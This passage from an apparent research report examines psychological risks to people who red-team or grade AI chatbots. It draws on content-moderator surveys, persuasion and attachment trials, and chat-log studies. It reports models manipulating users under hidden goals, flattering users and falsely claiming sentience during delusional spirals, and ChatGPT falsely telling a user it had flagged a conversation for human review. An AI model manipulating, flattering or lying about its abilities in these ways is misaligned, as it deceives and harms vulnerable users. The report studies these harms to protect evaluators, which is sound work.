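The differences in distress are about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and those in secondary trauma are slightly larger. The intervals are wide, so the true difference in distress could be trivial or large. Of the 46 moderators with daily exposure, 16 (35%) had distress scores in the healthy or low range, compared with about 66% of everyone else.

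Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, meaning that symptoms rise with exposure, but nearly all of the difference in their figures is between moderators who saw distressing material daily and everyone else. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored only about 0.2 points higher on either scale than those who saw it less often. If that pattern is real, giving someone several days a week without exposure would help more than reducing exposure that is already occasional. However, the groups are too small to establish the pattern, and the survey did not measure hours of exposure per day.

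General well-being did not differ significantly with exposure in either survey. This is odd, because well-being was strongly related to distress (a correlation of −0.59). Spence and DeMarco offer several explanations, including that cultural restraint keeps people from reporting distress and that the well-being scale is general and has no questions about work. The effect may also be too small for a sample of this size to detect. An employer who asks staff only how they feel in general could therefore miss symptoms that a trauma questionnaire would detect.

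Some evidence also favours the job. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their well-being had improved. The company's well-being service, which was designed for moderators, may be part of the reason, and answering angry customers all day is stressful too.

### Why these surveys cannot show cause

Spence and DeMarco surveyed each moderator once. This cross-sectional design can show that exposure and distress occur together, but not which came first.

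The researchers measured exposure by asking moderators about content they found distressing, so low mood could have raised reported exposure, rather than exposure lowering mood. For example, a moderator who became depressed after a divorce may find more of his queue upsetting than a colleague does, and so report daily exposure when she reports monthly exposure to the same posts. The earlier survey asked about material that the average person might find upsetting, which reduces the problem but still relies on a distressed person's judgement.

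Exposure and distress might also share a cause. A badly run team may get the worst material and the least help with it, so its members would be distressed partly because of the management. Adjusting for age and location does not remove that difference. Departures could bias the results in the opposite direction, because the moderators whom the work hurt most may have quit before the survey. The average time in the job was under two years.

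To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test new recruits before their first shift and follow them for a year or more, ideally after assigning them to queues at random. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, but they were taking part in a resilience programme, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the work.

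The earlier survey gives a reason to take working conditions seriously. Moderators who talked to colleagues about distressing material and received feedback on how their work helped users had less distress and secondary trauma, while those who felt bad about taking breaks had more. Once the researchers added these three factors to their analysis, the link between exposure and symptoms was no longer significant. They concluded that supportive colleagues and feedback reduce the effect of exposure. That may be right, but the analysis does not establish it, because the same result would appear if the teams with the worst content also had the worst conditions. To support their conclusion, the researchers would need to show that exposure harms people with support less than people without it.

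Gauthier and colleagues similarly argue that the amount of exposure alone does not determine the risk. They found that a poorer workplace culture was associated with more severe depression. Someone who runs a red team would still be wrong to ignore exposure, because every moderator in the international sample spent at least six hours a week on the work, and the study therefore provides little evidence about people who do almost none.

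### Ways of coping

Spence and DeMarco also found that moderators who dealt with stress by planning or taking action to improve the situation (problem-focused coping) tended to have less distress, less secondary trauma and better well-being. Those who used avoidant coping, such as denial or substance use, tended to fare worse on all three.

The paper contradicts itself on emotion-focused coping, which includes seeking comfort from others. One passage in the results links it to less distress, the next links it to more, and the discussion repeats the link to more distress. Employers should not use this study to discourage staff from seeking comfort, particularly as, in the earlier survey, moderators who talked to colleagues were doing better.

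Cause is uncertain here too, because drinking may make a moderator's symptoms worse, but people also drink because they have symptoms. Gauthier and colleagues provide somewhat stronger evidence because they contacted their American participants again after three months. Avoidant coping, frequent negative thoughts and stress outside work all predicted more severe PTSD and depression at that point. This order in time gives some support to a causal link, although many of the moderators already had symptoms at the start. Problem-focused coping also requires a problem that the worker can do something about. A tester can ask for a different brief, but if her manager always refuses, advice to plan and act is of little use.

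### One patient, and the courts

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a severe case of the disorder in a 35-year-old woman who came to a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona in 2022. She had no psychiatric history and had spent five years as a moderator, viewing material that included sexual assault and child abuse. She had had daily panic attacks for a year, along with intrusive images, insomnia and vivid nightmares. She was intensely afraid for her son's safety but avoided being near him. The illness interfered with her ability to work. Psychological treatment and sertraline, an antidepressant, helped only partly, and most of her symptoms persisted.

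A single case cannot show how often this happens or prove what caused it. Martinez-Sadurni and colleagues point to the timing and the match between her symptoms and the material. Her fear centred on her own child after years of looking at abused children, which makes a link with the job hard to dismiss. It also shows that the harm can extend into family life, which a workplace survey may not cover.

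Moderators have taken such claims to court. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a US lawsuit by moderators who accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. The settlement did not decide whether the work had caused their illness. In a case that Spence and DeMarco mention, a Spanish court ruled that one moderator's mental health condition was work-related. In Kenya, former Facebook moderators sued both Meta, which owns the platform, and Sama, the contractor that had employed them. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the country's courts could hear the claims against Meta, but it did not decide whether the work had injured the moderators. These cases matter to AI companies because moderators have sued the company whose content they reviewed as well as the contractor that paid them.

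### People who read AI conversations for a living

Some workers already do jobs that combine elements of moderation and red teaming. They read text that a chatbot produced or that people typed into it, usually without having taken part in the conversation.

Sama also supplied workers to OpenAI. Perrigo's TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), reported on people in Kenya who helped make ChatGPT less toxic by labelling passages about sexual abuse, murder, torture and self-harm. One of them had recurring visions after reading a sexual passage with a child present. In the interview, quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT pays Kenyan workers 2 an hour to review obscene content* (2023), he said that by Friday "you are disturbed from thinking through that picture," although he had read only text. Sama eventually cancelled the work because it was traumatic.

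A small team at OpenAI reads conversations in which users appear to be planning to hurt someone. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, team members may ban accounts, and the company may alert the police if serious physical harm to another person is imminent. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. One worker, Sarah, used to feel as though she read people's diaries for a living.

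A reader who finds a desperate message days after someone sent it is at risk of moral injury, because she may blame herself even if she could have done nothing. An evaluator who invents a suicidal user has no real person to worry about, but she may be more at risk if her employer also asks her to study real conversations to make her personas convincing.

A much larger group rates ordinary chats. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and criticise the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but they can still see sensitive details. Internal documents showed them training the model to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. Their work therefore resembles that of evaluators who grade transcripts for manipulation, although the flattery they read was addressed to someone else.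 Cox treats the practice mainly as a privacy risk for users, not as a hazard for the contractors.

Contractors like these may have little to fall back on if the work makes them ill. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, written with the campaign group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 US data workers, who train and test AI models, with 15 interviews. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations. Most (87%) said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training. A trade union has an interest in publicising poor conditions, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Still, most of these workers waited unpaid for their next task, which makes it hard to turn down a distressing one.

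### Comparing the two jobs

The finding that a quarter of some moderators score above a cutoff is not grounds for expecting a quarter of evaluators to develop PTSD. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that similar risks are emerging in red teaming, but they did not study red-teamers. Each difference between the two jobs has to be judged separately.

Moderators mostly look at pictures and video, while red-teamers mostly read. This should lower the risk of intrusions, since a reader does not see the injury itself. Confidence in this can be moderate at best, because none of these studies compared people who moderate only text with people who moderate video. The Kenyan worker's visions show that text alone can cause intrusions. Research cited by Gauthier and colleagues also links a habit of thinking in mental images to more intrusive memories, so red-teamers who picture what they read may be at greater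 risk. The advantage of text disappears when the model under test produces images, video or a human-sounding voice.

**Invented victims.** Moderators often see real people, and the children in abuse material are always real unless the material is synthetic. Most people in red-team transcripts are invented, which probably lowers the risk of secondary trauma considerably. This is one of the safer inferences here, though it holds less well for evaluators who read real users' chats. Slater's virtual-reality experiment, described earlier, suggests that invented suffering may not be harmless.

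**Red-teamers may work fewer hours with harmful material but find each hour more distressing.** The red-teamers in the AURA study spent far fewer hours a week with such material than most of the wider sample. Moderators may also have only 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and make thousands of decisions in a shift. Shorter hours should reduce fatigue and total exposure to harmful material. But many moderators spend much of their time on spam, and half of those surveyed by Spence and DeMarco saw distressing content once a month or less. A red-teamer whose task is to make a model cruel will see cruelty in nearly every successful session. If she does this for three hours every working day, she resembles the daily-exposure group despite her short week, so the difference in hours is a weak reason for reassurance.

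Red-teamers usually have more control over what they see than content moderators, who must review whatever comes next in the queue. Because red-teamers choose what to type, they can usually see trouble coming, change direction or leave a topic alone. Gauthier and colleagues cite research on other occupations that connects a lack of control at work with depression, so this control should lower the risk if testers are able to use it. But a tester who must complete forty attempts from a fixed list has little more control than a moderator, and even a careful tester can't predict what the model will do over a long conversation.

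A red-teamer who has coaxed a model into writing a threat can't take comfort, as a moderator can, in the thought that someone else made the material. This difference probably raises the risk of guilt and shame, but the evidence described earlier is too thin for much confidence. Nor does that evidence show how the difference affects the risk of intrusions, which might be smaller when a person knows what is coming.

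Moderators at large sites often work beside hundreds of people with the same job, while a red team may have five members and a freelancer at home works alone. If support from colleagues protects moderators, as the earlier Spence survey suggests, isolated evaluators would be at greater risk. But a close team of five could just as easily provide better support than a crowded floor, so the support evaluators get depends more on the employer than on the type of work.

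Paid moderators mostly review content addressed to other people, whereas a chatbot that tries to keep a user from leaving addresses the evaluator directly and adapts its messages to what she has said. This probably raises the risk of harm, especially shame, self-doubt and unwanted attachment, but the moderator surveys cannot show by how much. The nearest parallel is volunteers who moderate communities on sites such as Reddit and Twitch. Spence and DeMarco note that these volunteers commonly face harassment and abuse, often report guilt and feeling unappreciated, and that some give up moderating. However, their abusers are people with grudges, and harassment is seldom an attempt to make someone stay. Studies of chatbot users are therefore a better guide than surveys of moderators to the effects of a charming, needy or persuasive model.

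## What manipulative outputs do to the person they target

Researchers have randomly assigned thousands of people to chatbots that try to change their opinions or befriend them, but the evidence on delusions and lasting self-doubt comes mainly from individual cases. All of these people were users or paid study participants, so applying the results to evaluators is an inference, and it is less certain for some effects than for others.

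### Changed beliefs

AI models can shift people's political opinions in a short conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first two experiments, the models shifted opinion by about 14 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted it by about 8 points, even though they had helped choose the policies and had prepared for hours.

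Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fourth experiment measured charitable donations instead. The model raised more money than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The models' advantage over people seems to come from how much they write. Their replies were nearly 300 words long, and they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human reply length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and lost its lead over the debaters. The researchers had told the models to persuade by supplying information, so this is mostly evidence about persuasion, not about guilt or flattery, though some of the information was false.

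The nine Google DeepMind studies in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* come closer to what this report means by manipulation. About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a risky investment. The rest talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was also explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the explicitly instructed model's replies contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% of replies from the model that had only the goal.

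More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. The explicitly instructed model did better on some measures in the finance and health studies, but on most measures the two models had similar effects. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so when it had maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

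If the pattern carries over to companion chatbots, the most harmful line in the widower's conversation, described earlier, may be the quiet remark that his daughter never listens the way the model does, rather than the guilt-trip at bedtime. This is a large extrapolation from arguments about policy, but it is a reason not to judge an evaluator's risk by how unpleasant a transcript is to read.

A field experiment gives a much smaller estimate of a model's influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot in one group began to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Everyone else kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of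 them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a monthly payment by 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation changed it by 21.

The 1-point change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which only just passed the researchers' test for significance. The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the covert group never received the message. But even those who received it moved far less than people in the open conversation. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, inside a discussion of something else, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open chat.

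An evaluator's position is closer to the open conversation, because her brief ensures that the subject comes up and she stays with it for as long as the test requires. A manager who expects the 1-point effect because the model's tactics are subtle is probably relying on results from the wrong half of the experiment.

Two differences make it uncertain how well these results apply to evaluators. Participants in these experiments spoke for themselves, while an evaluator often speaks for an invented person, and arguments aimed at a widower's circumstances may be less persuasive to a 31-year-old woman playing him. An evaluator also repeats the scenario many times, which could sustain an effect that would otherwise fade or make the arguments stale. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

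Study participants also had protections that an employer may not think to give its own staff. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the Google DeepMind studies. The researchers invented the investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups, so nobody could lose savings or take a useless supplement. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the deception, read an account of it and took a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), everyone whom a model had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a structured correction. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, participants learned at the end what their chatbot had been trying to achieve.

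An evaluator knows from the start that the model may manipulate her, which removes the ethical problem of deceit, but she still needs to be told which of its claims were false. If a model has given her thirty claims about a vaccine or an investment, she can know that it was built to manipulate her and still not know which ones to disbelieve.

### Emotional attachment

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of attachment to AI. They altered a language model's internal activity to raise or lower its friendliness by degrees. At the warm end it joked, confided and expressed interest in the relationship, while at the cold end it was formal and distant. They randomly assigned 1,996 British adults to one of five friendliness settings and to either emotional or political topics.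 Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The warm models were more engaging at first, but much of that advantage faded over the month, while attachment grew. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings were about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm models. Sadness rose over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, when the conversations were about to stop. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model.

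Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about people who came to like the model less while missing it more. About 23% of participants fitted that pattern. The researchers treat it as a possible sign of dependency, not a diagnosis. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when they also discuss emotional matters with it.

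The trial found no measurable effect of warmth on loneliness, depression or general well-being. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations. A further comparison suggested that the politics group had improved while the emotional group had stayed the same. Four weeks may be too short for harm to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. However, only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and an observational study cannot rule out that people who were becoming lonelier used the chatbot more.

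The month-long trial is relevant to evaluators who test companion chatbots, because a tester who returns to the same persona every day for weeks has much the same routine as the trial's participants. The tester who drew on her father's death was having an emotional conversation even if she used a false name. Emotional topics also made participants more comfortable disclosing personal information than political topics did, and the gap more than doubled over the month. If that holds for evaluators, a transcript from week four may contain more about the tester's own life than one from week one.

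In a parallel study from the same trial, 1,506 people had one session with the model, and a month later its warmth had made no detectable difference to their wish for AI companionship. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form. An evaluator who tests a different model each day is therefore probably at less risk of attachment than one who spends a month with a single companion, even if both work the same hours.

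Precautions should cover moderately warm models as well as the most effusive ones. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment was highest at a moderately warm setting and fell at the warmest, perhaps because participants found that much emotion from a machine off-putting. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was closer to that moderate peak than to either extreme. A chatbot that remembers a tester's week and asks a good question about it is harder to dismiss than one that declares its love in the third message.

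### Reinforced delusions

It would be unethical to randomly assign people to a chatbot that feeds their delusions, so the evidence here is observational. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through a support group. The logs held 391,562 messages, most of them from conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers defined 28 categories of message, had another AI model apply them to the logs, and checked a sample by hand.

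They classed 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and flattery and agreement appeared in over 70% by one of the paper's figures and over 80% by another. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that somebody was watching them. One user killed himself while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

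After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in one of the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to falsely claim or imply sentience. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romantic messages may not have caused this, since someone who is already absorbed may both declare love and keep talking.

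The 19 logs also cannot show how often chatbots reinforce delusions, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, and some of those users would have been ill without ChatGPT. At that rate, a red team of 50 would have no such case in most weeks. Evaluators differ from ordinary users in health and exposure, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests a risk that is severe but rare.

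In one of the 19 histories, the user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. This case is particularly relevant to people who role-play as part of their job, because it shows that someone who knows at the start that a conversation is fiction may no longer know it some weeks later. A single case does not show that role-play leads to delusion, and millions of people write stories with chatbots without coming to harm.

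Long conversations can change the model as well as the person. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a 116-message conversation about the belief that reality is a computer simulation. A researcher created the conversation by playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually lost touch with reality. The chatbot he talked to took a name, claimed to be conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence. The team then gave each model none of this history, the first 50 messages or all of it, followed by test messages from Lee, and human raters graded the replies.

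GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were more dangerous, and they tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer, and the longer history led them to intervene more firmly. They sometimes used their existing relationship with Lee, admitting earlier mistakes so that Lee would not feel betrayed when they changed course. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the ranking is out of date, but the method shows why a short test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

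Nicholls and colleagues measured the models' replies, not their effect on readers, but one can infer from the results that an evaluator's exposure may rise faster than her hours. If a model deteriorates during a conversation, its hundredth message can be worse than its first fifty combined, and she has to reach that point because a shorter test would miss the fault. Whether such a conversation could cause a delusion in a healthy tester is a separate question. The few known cases mostly involve far longer contact, under conditions that a workplace can prevent, such as isolation and lack of sleep.

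### Distrust and self-doubt

Someone who realises that a chatbot has been manipulating her may come to distrust the chatbot, AI in general or her own judgement. The experiments deal mainly with the first two. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot had argued covertly rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it. The differences were only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and they trusted the platform about as much as other users did.

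Warning people about AI persuasion does not appear to make them distrust AI in general either. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a conversation that chatbots can have motives to persuade and may present facts selectively. General trust in AI fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, too little to distinguish from no change. Both results come from mild encounters about politics, so they are weak grounds for predicting the outlook of someone who has spent a year collecting examples of models lying. Some distrust may be warranted after that experience.

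Self-doubt is harder to study, and the best-known account of it concerns one man. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness. Over about 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a formula of limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He stopped believing this after around three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Afterwards he felt betrayed and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

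That worry is different from the delusion, because Brooks still distrusted his own mind after he had given up the false belief. An evaluator who catches herself believing a model could react the same way, but more mildly, and the thought that resisting manipulation is her job could make the reaction worse. This is a guess from one extreme case. The Korean red-teamers described earlier showed no significant fall in individual self-esteem after a session, although their chatbots' outputs were not aimed at making them doubt themselves.

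### Does expertise protect?

Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety, before leaving in January 2025. He later read Brooks's entire conversation. Near the end, after Brooks realised that the chatbot was feeding his delusions, it told him that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI and that the company had marked it for human review. ChatGPT could not do this, as Adler knew from his time there. But he told Nolan that the claim was "so convincing and so adamant" that he wondered whether the company had added the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

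This is one mild case. Adler was reading somebody else's transcript, so the chatbot was not addressing him, and his doubt lasted only until he checked. The doubt was also partly reasonable, since companies do add features and he had been away for months. The case shows that a specialist can know how a system works and still find a false statement about it persuasive, but not how often that happens or whether an expert in conversation with the model would have been more or less easily misled.

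Knowing the subject may help people resist the models a little. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). Familiarity with the chatbot did not obviously help. In the field experiment on basic income, the covert arguments had a larger effect on the platform's heaviest users, though most such differences between groups could be due to chance.

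Evaluators have advantages over ordinary users, and forewarning is the one with the best evidence. Orchinik and Rand tested a warning on 3,208 Americans who each talked to a model about a political question. Without the warning, participants moved 8.4 points towards the model's position on average, and the warning cut that movement by about 48%. In one of the two experiments, the researchers also told some participants which side the model would argue, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

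These experiments included no evaluators, so they don't show how much of the effect an evaluator would resist. She might resist more than half, because she has had a much stronger warning than a paragraph on a screen, but she could also stop noticing a warning that applies to every working day. In the conspiracy experiments, the models convinced many participants even though they had read in the consent form that what they were about to hear might not be accurate.

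The red-teamer's adversarial stance should help too. She has to find and name tactics, which gives her a reason to examine a compliment instead of enjoying it. But manipulation testing often requires her to at least appear unguarded. To find out how the model treats a lonely man, she must answer as a lonely man would, and she may not be able to analyze the reply until the session is over.

Being paid protects an evaluator less than one might expect. She can tell herself that she talks to the model for the money and not because she likes it, but Kirk and colleagues paid their participants £12 an hour and many of them still became attached. The people whose opinions shifted in the persuasion experiments were also paid. Pay can also keep someone in a conversation that an unpaid user would have ended.

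A fixed end to each session probably protects best against delusion. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours in a few weeks, and an employer can prevent that by limiting sessions. Time limits do much less against persuasion, which needs only 14 minutes, or attachment, which grew in sessions of ten minutes or less. They also only help if the evaluator does not open the same chatbot at home.

Together, these advantages probably make a typical evaluator safer than a typical user who has the same conversation. But she may not be safer overall, because she has many more such conversations, with models she has deliberately provoked.

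### How an influenced evaluator misgrades

Influence also makes the test less reliable. An evaluator who has come to like a model may read its guilt-tripping as affection, and one who has accepted its argument may label a misleading claim as a fair point. Her labels may become less accurate even while she feels well and enjoys her work.

No experiment described here measured this drift in evaluators, but two results make it plausible. First, participants in the persuasion experiments could barely sense falsehood. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. An evaluator checks claims more carefully than a survey participant does, but she cannot check everything and will tend to check what already seems odd. Second, warm models shifted participants' view of the AI from tool toward friend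 by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and people tend to excuse their friends.

The effect on a reported manipulation rate is easy to work out. Let *p* be the true share of replies that are manipulative, *s* the share of those that the grader catches, and *f* the share of honest replies that she wrongly flags. Then:

reported rate = (*p* × *s*) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose a company compares the same number of replies from two models, one blunt and one charming. The charming model manipulates more often, but the grader has come to like it and so catches fewer of its attempts.

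| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies | 200 | 300 |
| Share the grader catches | 90% | 60% |
| Manipulative replies caught | 180 | 180 |
| Honest replies wrongly flagged (5%) | 40 | 35 |
| Reported manipulation rate | 22.0% | 21.5% |

The true rates are 20% and 30%, yet the more manipulative model scores slightly better. Ordinary carelessness would be less damaging, because a careless grader misses things in both models. Here the error grows with the manipulativeness that the test is meant to measure, and a larger sample will not remove it.

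Distrust instead raises the reported rate. If 100 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, a grader who catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest replies reports 13.5%. If a bad month has made her suspicious and she wrongly flags 15%, she reports 22.5%, and the developers may spend weeks on a fault that is much smaller than it seems. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. A charmed grader who catches only 60 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the honest replies reports 10.5%, close to the true rate of 10%, even though she has missed 40 manipulative replies.

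A team can check for this bias by having someone who took no part in the conversation label the same replies without seeing the first labels. If the tester who held the conversation consistently finds less manipulation than the outside reader, and the gap is widest for the most likeable models, a likely explanation is that the models influenced the tester. Another possibility is that the tester understood remarks that look sinister out of context.

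Some disagreement is normal even among people who have not been targeted by manipulative outputs. Moore and colleagues had members of their own team label messages from the 19 logs. On whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, their agreement was only 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI model that labelled the full logs agreed with the human majority at only 0.08, so using it in place of people would not have solved the problem.

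That category includes the kind of claim that briefly fooled Adler. Rereading the line would not have told him whether ChatGPT could report a conversation to OpenAI, so he had to ask the company. A grader who meets such a claim also needs someone to ask.

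## Deciding who is exposed, to what and for how long

An employer decides much of an evaluator's exposure before testing starts. Suppose a team of five has to test a companion chatbot in 600 conversations of about 20 minutes each. Its manager must decide which conversations need a human tester, then whom to ask and on what terms, and finally how many hours a week each person should spend on the work.

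### Which conversations need a person

One language model can play the user (a "simulated user") and another can grade the replies. Each spares evaluators some exposure but also makes mistakes that people tend not to make.

Simulated users tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The models gave all their details at once and seldom showed frustration. When the service agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of objecting. They also rated the agent too highly. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

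Changing a flight is very different from talking to a needy companion, but a simulated user's excessive agreeableness could matter more with the companion. In the earlier example, the chatbot tried to make the widower feel guilty when he said he was going to bed, and a simulated widower who readily agrees to stay might never trigger that behavior.

The one direct comparison on manipulation, in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, found an error in the other direction. The model used more manipulative tactics with simulated users than with real participants, probably because the two behave differently in conversation. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions on shopping tasks. Simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so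 a team cannot correct its results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated users also worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a team that relied on them would know least about how a model treats those people.

Simulating whether a user would believe the model is harder still. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used an older experiment in which people read the start of an AI answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. With college mathematics questions, people relied on 90% of confidently worded answers and 15% of doubtful ones. The model Phi 3.5 relied on 95% of the confident answers and 83% of the doubtful ones, and another model relied on none. In a more carefully balanced version of the test, the best model's rates differed from people's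 by an average of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for guessing the overall human average every time. These were open models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

This last weakness matters less for red teaming than it may seem, because an evaluator pretending to be a widower cannot measure whether manipulation works either.

A different problem with AI graders is that people have to teach and check them first. To validate its grader, the DeepMind team collected labels for 499 model replies, including 5,401 from crowdworkers and others from experts and its own researchers. The team then used the grader only for conversations about public policy, because it had not validated the grader on finance or health. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people label harmful content to train the tools that are supposed to protect them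 from it. Three of the interviewees found their automated tools inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The AI grader described earlier barely agreed with people on the subtler question of whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities.

AI graders should be less prone than human graders to the drift in judgement described earlier, because they have not spent an hour being flattered by the chatbot they are grading. However, they may have biases of their own.

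It makes sense to automate the repetitive testing. Simulated users can rerun a scenario a hundred times, try it with new personas and repeat it after each change to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation in this way to estimate how often a failure occurs. People can then check the graders and look for tactics that nobody has thought to simulate. The attacks people write can also become automated tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI took prompts that people had written to attack its image generator, DALL-E 3, had GPT-4 produce more of the same kind, and built repeatable tests from the results.

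A tester can also work through a character described in the third person, which puts some distance between her and the attack. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests that this may help protect testers' well-being and allow more aggressive probing, but may also make the test less like what real users experience. That would be a considerable drawback for a brief about lonely widowers.

### When only the worst cases are left

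Pendse and colleagues warn that automation may leave human testers with the material that automated tools handle badly, which may be more disturbing than what testers see now. They offer no data for this prediction, but a similar effect follows arithmetically from sorting the material.

Suppose simulated users hold all 600 conversations, of which 120 are upsetting, and an AI grader picks out exactly those 120 for a team of five to read. If the team had handled all 600, each person would have had 120 conversations, 24 of them upsetting. After sorting, each person has only the 24 upsetting ones, so their total hours fall by four-fifths but the concentration of upsetting material rises fivefold. Someone who works on these conversations for six hours a week gets through 18, all of them upsetting, compared with three or four upsetting ones a week before.

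Nobody knows which of these matters more. Spence and DeMarco's survey of moderators, described earlier, found most of the extra distress among people who saw distressing material every day, which is a reason to avoid weeks of only bad cases. Pendse and colleagues also cite advice to keep social workers' caseloads varied, though that advice was meant to prevent compassion fatigue, a loss of feeling for other people caused by one's job.

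Mixing in some of the 480 conversations that the grader passed would dilute the material and test the grader. If the team checks 20 of them at random and finds no manipulation, the 480 could still include as many as 65 manipulative conversations, at the usual 95% confidence level. Checking 100 and finding none would lower that to about a dozen, but would take another 33 hours of mostly harmless reading.

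Automated grading reduces people's exposure only if software also plays the user, or if it spares someone else from reading the transcript. An evaluator who held the conversation herself has already been exposed by the time it is graded.

### What recruits need to know

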